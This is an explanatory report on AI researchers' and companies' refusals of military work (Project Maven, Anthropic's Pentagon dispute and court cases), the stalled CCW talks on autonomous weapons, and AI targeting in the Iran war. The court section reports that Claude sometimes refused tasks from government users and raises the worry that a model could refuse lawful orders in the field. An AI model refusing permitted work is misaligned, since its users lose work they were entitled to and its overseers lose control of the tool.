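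The pledge put few limits on its signers, including two of the best known. Musk signed it and both letters, but in February 2026 Bloomberg reported that his companies SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarms that obey spoken commands. Hassabis, who signed the 2015 letter and the pledge, later defended Google's decision to drop its own ban on weapons work. Neither man necessarily broke the pledge, which does not address most military AI, but people who read it as a refusal to help armed forces were mistaken.

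### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's leading science universities, and the arms company Hanwha Systems opened a research center for AI and defense. The Korea Times described the center as joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. The center's planned projects included command software, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and systems for tracking and recognizing objects.

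On April 4 Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit the university, host its staff or join its research projects until its president, Sung-Chul Shin, promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Shin gave that assurance almost immediately, and the researchers called off the boycott within a week.

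The KAIST boycott got what it asked for faster than any other effort by AI researchers. KAIST depends on foreign collaborators, so it had a lot to lose from a boycott, and the demand was easy to meet. Shin said KAIST had never intended to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott produced a public commitment but stopped no project. The center stayed open with Hanwha as its partner. Hanwha remained free to do other work elsewhere, and the South Korean government had made no commitment.

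### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to identify objects in drone footage with AI, because analysts could not watch the footage fast enough. Google joined as a subcontractor that September. Most of its staff found out in early 2018, and about 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

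In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in March 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but would go on working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The staff got the decision they wanted on Maven and roughly half of the policy they had asked for.

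The Pentagon found other suppliers. Business Insider reported in 2019 that Palantir, a data analysis company that has always sought military and intelligence work, had taken over much of the project. The weapons start-up Anduril joined too, and contract records later showed that Microsoft and Amazon had subcontracts. Google's managers had told staff that the company's share of the original project was worth $9 million. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that had grown out of Maven, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

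A less famous refusal at Google came closer to withholding a skill. In 2018 nine engineers declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data physically separate from everyone else's, because Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed the feature. That October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. The Pentagon lost one bidder but still had Amazon and Microsoft, which could do the job. By December 2022 Google was one of four companies sharing a successor contract worth up to $9 billion.

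The Maven protest may also have influenced the Pentagon, which asked an outside advisory board in July 2018 to draft ethical principles for military AI and adopted a version in February 2020. The protest was probably one reason for the principles, because officials wanted technology companies to trust them again. The principles call for human judgment, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not rule out any weapon.

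Employee pressure failed at Microsoft a few months after it worked at Google. In February 2019 employees demanded that Microsoft cancel a $479 million contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying that the company would not withhold technology from democratically elected institutions.

### How company rules moved

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. The company removed that phrase that month, The Intercept reported, but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or hurt people. OpenAI said it was working on cybersecurity with the Pentagon's research agency and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril on defenses against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth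 up to $200 million.

In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter that cited the company's AI principles and urged it to end its military contracts. Google did not end them. In February 2025 it deleted its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and a colleague explained the change in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies which share their values should work with governments to support national security.

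The rule the Maven protesters won lasted less than seven years, and Google needed no outside body's agreement to remove it. Companies had several reasons to change course. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made defense work more respectable, executives worried about China, and governments were offering large contracts to an industry with enormous costs. Staff who objected also had less leverage than in 2018, when Google was competing hard for a small number of AI specialists and tolerated open dissent.

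By mid-2025 the Pentagon had agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to do military work. American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to the March 2026 preliminary injunction ruling in the company's case. Judge Rita Lin writes in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic built special models for national security customers and obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. She adds that the company's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two uses the Pentagon might want, "mass surveillance of Americans and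 lethal autonomous warfare".

These were only contractual limits. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. Better models might resolve the concern about reliability, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

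On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, in a section of a memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". At a meeting on February 24, he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that the two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the country had to be protected from Anthropic and the second that the country needed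 it.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal determinations followed on March 3. On March 4 a Pentagon official who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

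### Rivals and their staff

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had tried to prevent this. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their companies' leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the same two uses. They argued that the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the others would give in.

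OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's contract with the Pentagon protected both principles. The contract let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes but barred them from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so that protection is weaker than Anthropic's flat prohibition. After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI renegotiated within days and added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's employees that soon leaked.

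The added clause is the best evidence that pressure in 2026 changed a contract. Altman could ask for it partly because the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and did not want to lose another. Outsiders cannot check whether anyone obeys it.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. A 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. A 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology, and requires all disputes to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, as did former military leaders and several civil liberties groups.

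Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but the appeals court refused to do so in April. Its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it, had given it no chance to respond, and had misused the 2010 law. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Officials had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When the company showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it,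 officials argued instead that it might poison a future update. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk under the 2018 law. Anthropic trains its values into Claude, and Claude had sometimes refused tasks that government users gave it. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. The majority rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for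 its opinions on AI regulation.

The two judges disagreed about the facts as well as the law. Lin found that the refusals came from a civilian version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix them, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the overseas operation. Her findings are good evidence against the charge of sabotage, but they address Katsas's worry less well, because a model can refuse an order in the field without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Any company's model could do that, though, and the Pentagon singled out the model of a company that had said no to it.

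Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, while her two colleagues focused on how unpredictable AI is.

For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

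On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

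Even if Anthropic wins completely in court, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Lin stressed that the government is free to choose its AI supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. The courts are deciding how severely the government may punish a company that refuses its terms.

### Sorting the results

| Outcome | Where it happened | How much it changed |
|---|---|---|
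| Delay | Google's postponed security feature, the six-month phase-out of Claude | Probably months for the Pentagon, though Google itself stayed out of some work for years |
| Replacement by another supplier | Palantir and others on Maven, OpenAI and xAI in 2026 | The military got the capability anyway |
| Changed terms | KAIST's assurance, OpenAI's clause on surveillance | Narrow promises that outsiders can't check |
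| Retaliation | The measures against Anthropic | Large losses, by the company's account, and a warning to other suppliers |
| Changed state policy | Possibly the Pentagon's 2020 principles | No weapon ruled out, and Hegseth's 2026 order pushed the other way |

The most common result of refusal is replacement, because refusal works only when few others can do the job. Google's engineers were very good at recognizing objects in video, but so were engineers at several other companies. Claude was harder to replace. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace it, and officials were still negotiating with Anthropic after declaring the company a threat. Yet at least two rivals were ready to sell the Pentagon a comparable model the same week.

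Protests worked best against employers. Google's managers and KAIST's president each gave up something worth little to them to keep people they needed. Microsoft, which had a bigger contract and a chief executive who believed in the work, gave up nothing. None of the protesters had similar leverage over the Pentagon.

Outside dictatorships, retaliation has no close parallel in the history of biological and chemical weapons. Nixon's government ignored some of its scientific critics and took advice from others, but did not try to ruin their employers, perhaps because Meselson and his colleagues had nothing the Army needed, whereas the Pentagon wanted what Anthropic was selling. The threat of retaliation also affects companies that have not yet refused anything. CCIA, a technology industry group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling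 widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

### Should AI staff refuse?

People who think AI staff should support national defense usually make a democratic argument that voters choose the government, which answers for how it fights, but do not elect engineers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He objects to a company becoming essential to military operations while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what their tools will do. Fox News reported that the acting attorney general took a similar view in April, telling the public that control of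 the military belongs to the government, not a tech company.

Some also argue that refusal makes the resulting systems worse. If the most careful engineers leave, less careful ones will build the targeting software. Better software could spare civilians whom tired analysts would misidentify. Rival states will build their own systems regardless. When Google left Maven, American defense officials complained that the company was still pursuing business in China.

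The argument from democracy is strong against a company that wants a veto over particular operations, but weaker against one that states its limits in advance and offers to help the customer switch suppliers, as Amodei repeatedly did. Governments routinely accept limits from other suppliers or buy elsewhere. Limiting the military to "lawful" uses also restricts it less than it seems to, because Congress has passed few laws about military AI and the Pentagon writes much of the policy itself.

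Defenders of refusal make more modest claims than the 2015 campaign did. In 2020, Belfield counted Maven among the AI community's successes because it changed what a leading company would do. Refusal can also make a private negotiation public. Few Americans knew what the Pentagon's AI contracts allowed until Anthropic turned one down, and OpenAI's surveillance clause came out of the argument that followed. A few months' delay can matter too if someone uses it to test the systems or pass a law, but after Maven the Pentagon used the time mainly to find new contractors.

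People on both sides of the debate over working with the military can cite Anthropic as an example. The company had leverage only because it had spent more than a year making itself useful to the military, which supports those who say that researchers gain influence by taking part. But that influence ended as soon as the company used it to say no. A company that had refused all military work from the start would have avoided complicity, but its refusal would hardly have affected the Pentagon.

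Fujimoto and Benz, who both work at an American government laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that diplomats can't limit military AI without technical help from AI researchers. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a missile's warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has an equivalent test for what an AI model will do. Developing one would require people who know the most advanced models well, and most of them work for companies that now sell those models to armed forces.

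## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW since 2014 without starting to negotiate a treaty. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, most of them wanted to start, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". They agreed instead to spend two more years drafting a text that may not be legally binding.

### How the talks work

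The CCW is a framework treaty. Its members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The treaty has 128 members and five protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members meet every year and hold a longer review conference about every five years.

An expert group open to every member does most of the work on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the group's chair drafts a report after each session and the members adopt the final version by consensus. A single government can therefore block the experts' report, the opening of negotiations or the finished protocol.

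The group's best-known early result was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the members endorsed in 2019. In 2023 the members asked the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomacy, an "instrument" can be anything from a binding treaty to a statement of good intentions. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a speech published by the Government of the Netherlands, the country's disarmament ambassador called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The mandate let governments draft rules together before they agreed on whether the rules would be binding. The members' own annual meetings decided little in these years, and Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, recorded that the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes.

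The experts adopted their elements on September 4, 2026. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news outlet, summarizes them from the conference papers. Under these elements, a weapon does not count as autonomous if the person planning the attack has chosen the specific target and the timing. States should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit the target types, area and duration of an attack, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. People remain responsible for what the weapons do.

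Most of this restates the existing laws of war, which already require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. The Red Cross complained that the experts had not agreed on any specific prohibition. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and weapons whose behavior users can't predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support, but the experts left it out of their final text.

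### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution. Its resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show roughly where governments stand. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes each autumn before the full Assembly does.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
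| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The resolutions have become more demanding. The 2025 text asked CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main coalition campaigning for a treaty. The 2026 text called on them to begin negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

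States can vote for one of these resolutions without promising to accept a treaty. The United States voted for the first one, in 2023, while opposing negotiations. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in November 2026 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The campaign's own headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes them all as supporters. Either way, the count is well short of 163.

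In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The Associated Press now describes this as a deadline for launching negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). States have missed that easier deadline too, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026.

### Five days in Geneva

Governments came to the Seventh Review Conference on November 16 divided over what to do next. In October, a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had called for a mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which cites The Guardian's reporting. Seven of the strongest supporters (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft treaty within a year. The United States proposed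 a five-year process to produce guidelines.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A nonbinding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| The seven states | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What the conference adopted | An instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | 2028 | 10 days a year |

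At the start of the conference, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and the Red Cross speak. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Arete News covered the dispute on the opening day in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The fullest account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. According to Løvold, a clear majority at first backed a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the important parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a new draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.

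During the night the treaty's supporters made repeated concessions. They offered an instrument with both binding and nonbinding provisions, and then, at about 2 a.m., a text "to negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 the drafters had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference closed shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, November 21.

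The final document gives the experts until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The experts will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Their report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will first meet under this mandate on March 1, 2027.

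The compromise gave treaty supporters the deadline they had asked for and the United States the shorter meetings it wanted. The talks advanced a little, because the group will now write the instrument instead of listing elements for one. But any member can still veto the recommendation in 2028.

Most press accounts blame Russia for the objections on the last night, and Løvold also blames the United States. The final document does not name the states that objected. The American delegation had argued against binding rules for months, but it probably had little need to block anything itself because Russia refused even to negotiate.

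Officials and campaigners described the result very differently. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, praised a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short, and urged governments to start work on Monday (KSL, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate had been watered down, and Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, called the outcome "an empty agreement".

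### What the opponents want

The American position has changed less than the votes suggest. The first Trump administration argued in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) that the new technology could help armies obey the laws of war. In 2023 the Biden administration said it was "not the right time" to negotiate, and worried that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that complied (Breaking Defense, 2023). The United States combined these arguments in a paper it submitted in November 2026. It argued that governments can revise a nonbinding text as the technology changes and apply it at once without ratifying anything. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown that new legal limits are needed.

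American domestic policy is consistent with this. A Pentagon directive, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires the armed forces to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each target.

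In February 2023, the United States offered other governments something similar, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Dozens of countries have endorsed it, but not Russia or China. The declaration's ten measures include legal reviews, testing, training for users and the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States stressed that the measures cover the full range of military AI, not only autonomous weapons. However, the declaration doesn't require endorsing states to give up any weapons, and nobody checks whether they carry out the measures.

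Russia maintains that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. It argued in an earlier paper, which it cited again in Geneva, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. It also defends the consensus rule, which guarantees that its interests will be taken into account.

Israel has long taken a similar view of the law and has urged other governments to keep an open mind about the weapons' benefits, such as greater precision. India chaired the expert group in its first two years and was one of the four countries that voted against the 2023 resolution. It wants to keep the subject in the CCW and has called a binding treaty premature. It has also warned against rules that would stigmatize a technology or widen the gap between countries that have it and those that do not.

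China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. The ban would hardly affect anyone, because China defined these weapons so narrowly that few commanders would want one. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal, free of human control throughout a mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

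### What the supporters want

The states that want a treaty argue that the laws of war assume humans make the decisions. They say that a commander can judge whether an attack is proportionate, while a machine can only follow its programming, and that it may be unclear who is to blame when a machine kills the wrong people. The seven states added in their November paper that governments should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of discussing them all again.

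Some supporters do have military strength. France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries, and Pakistan, which has called for a ban since the talks began, has nuclear weapons. But France and Germany favor a two-part treaty that would ban only weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. Using such weapons is already illegal, so the ban itself would barely restrict them further. The regulations would matter more, and governments have barely begun to discuss how strict to make them.

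Some governments worry more about which countries would join a treaty. In 2024 Japan said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons without human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to binding ones and wanted the countries with advanced technology to take part. Its neighbors include China, Russia and North Korea, none of which voted for the 2026 resolution. A treaty without them would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

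### The laser precedent

The CCW agreed on a ban under the same consensus rule in 1995, so the rule alone does not explain the lack of a treaty. The 1995 protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had deployed them widely at the time, and 111 states had joined the protocol by May 2026. According to The Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. That is roughly right, although members agreed in 2003 on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

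Blinding lasers were a real threat in 1995. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could have damaged eyes, and a Chinese company was marketing a laser weapon at arms fairs. The Red Cross had been bringing together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts since 1989. In September 1995 the Pentagon, which had resisted a ban, renounced lasers intended to cause permanent blindness. The CCW adopted the protocol the next month, and the Army canceled its rifle-mounted laser.

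The ban on blinding lasers was possible largely because it was narrow. Armies kept the lasers they cared about, which measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle an enemy, and the protocol excuses any blindness these cause by accident. They gave up little, because they could already shoot the soldiers a blinding laser would target. The 2015 open letter cites physicists' support for the treaty, but there is better evidence that the Red Cross's campaign and the Pentagon's change of position helped bring it about. The CCW might also adopt an equally narrow ban on autonomous weapons. A ban based on China's five criteria would be that narrow, and would cover almost none of the weapons that armies are now developing.

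### Treaties without the major powers

Governments that can't get a treaty in the CCW can negotiate one elsewhere, as they have done twice. In May 1996, CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. Negotiators met in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for South Korea's border, and left when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty banning the mines.

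Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the same course. In November 2006 the CCW failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate. Norway started separate talks three months later, and 107 countries adopted a ban in May 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of both treaties. In 2011 the CCW considered a weaker protocol, which the United States supported. About 50 countries, many of them members of the new treaty, rejected it because it would have made the weapons look legitimate again.

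Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also had some effect on countries that never joined, probably because it made the weapons embarrassing. The United States almost entirely stopped using antipersonnel mines after 1991, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to Korea. But Trump relaxed that policy in 2020. Biden restored it in 2022, then approved sending mines to Ukraine in late 2024. The treaty has not restrained Russia, which has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022.

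Treaty supporters could take autonomous weapons to a conference of willing states or to the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Løvold thinks supporters now have to leave the CCW. They would get a stronger text, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build the weapons in large numbers.

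### The states that left

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested whether members would keep these promises when they felt threatened. Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions treaty, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to do so. That same month the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said that security in the region had fundamentally deteriorated and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland, which has the longest border with Russia in Europe after Ukraine, also decided to leave. It had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. All five countries had left the landmine treaty by the end of February 2026.

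Ukraine could not legally follow them, because the treaty does not let a member leave during a war. In July 2025, Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for.

These governments still believed that mines harm civilians, but they decided that a long, exposed border made the weapons worth having. The treaty still had some influence, since the five withdrew openly and waited out the six months' notice instead of making mines in secret. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in, as did about 160 other members, though most of them face no comparable threat.

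None of the six has left the BWC or the CWC, and no other country ever has. Ukraine, which accuses Russia of thousands of chemical attacks, has a stronger excuse than most for wanting to respond in kind. Facing the same enemy at the same time, these governments gave up a ban on a weapon they thought would help defend their territory and kept the bans on weapons that probably would not. Military value may not be the whole explanation, because the taboo against chemical and biological weapons is stronger than the one against mines, and Ukraine would risk losing Western support by breaking it. But a well-known treaty, a Nobel Prize-winning campaign and a quarter of a century of public disapproval did not stop the states nearest to Russia from wanting mines back.

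## How far does the chemical and biological record carry over to military AI?

Armed forces already fight with AI, so if usefulness matters as much as the landmine withdrawals suggest, military AI will be harder to restrain than anything states have banned so far. But the fate of chemical and biological weapons also depended on whether states had a substitute, how much the public detested the weapons, whether anyone could check that states were complying with a ban, how closely the weapons resembled civilian technology, and who employed the experts.

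| Feature | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military utility | Low, with one large-scale use | Moderate, mainly against people without protection | High, from intelligence work to drone guidance |
| Substitute | Nuclear weapons | Explosives, and nuclear weapons for deterrence | Mostly slower human work |
| Public revulsion | Very strong | Strong | Strong against machines that hunt people, weak against the rest |
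| Verification | None | Declarations and inspections | No agreed method |
| Separability from civilian technology | Low | Low, though filled munitions are recognizable | Very low |
| Who employs the experts | Mostly governments and universities | Governments and chemical companies | A few AI companies, plus defense contractors |

### AI in current wars

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as O'Connor recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American forces chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's staff protested against in 2018. By April 8, the White House had counted more than 13,000 American strikes in Iran.

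*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, then suggests which unit is best placed to hit a target and with what weapon. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this. Since late 2024 Maven has also included Anthropic's Claude, which let officers request lists of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone attacks it.

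It is less clear whether this speed wins wars. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace of strikes with victory. In July the American commander in the region reportedly warned Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein is criticizing the strategy, though, and nothing suggests that the armed forces want to go back to the slower method. Officers are asking for more AI, whereas the founders of biological weapons programs often had to persuade skeptical officers that germs had a use.

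In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so manufacturers have added AI software that keeps a drone on its target after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. In most of these systems, a person still picks the target.

### The Minab school strike

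On the first day of the Iran war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other counts exceed 170. The school had once been part of a military base, and American records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

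Nobody has established how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error probably did not come from new technology. The newspaper added that Claude does not directly create targets, whereas The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes it as having suggested about 1,000 on the first day. Most of the known failures were human:

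- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread and the military's systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes.
- Officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to CNN's sources in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
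- Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

In October, Bloomberg's sources also said that the school was among the sites Maven recommended, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which relays the report, notes that Bloomberg did not describe the software as ordering the attack. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by November 26.

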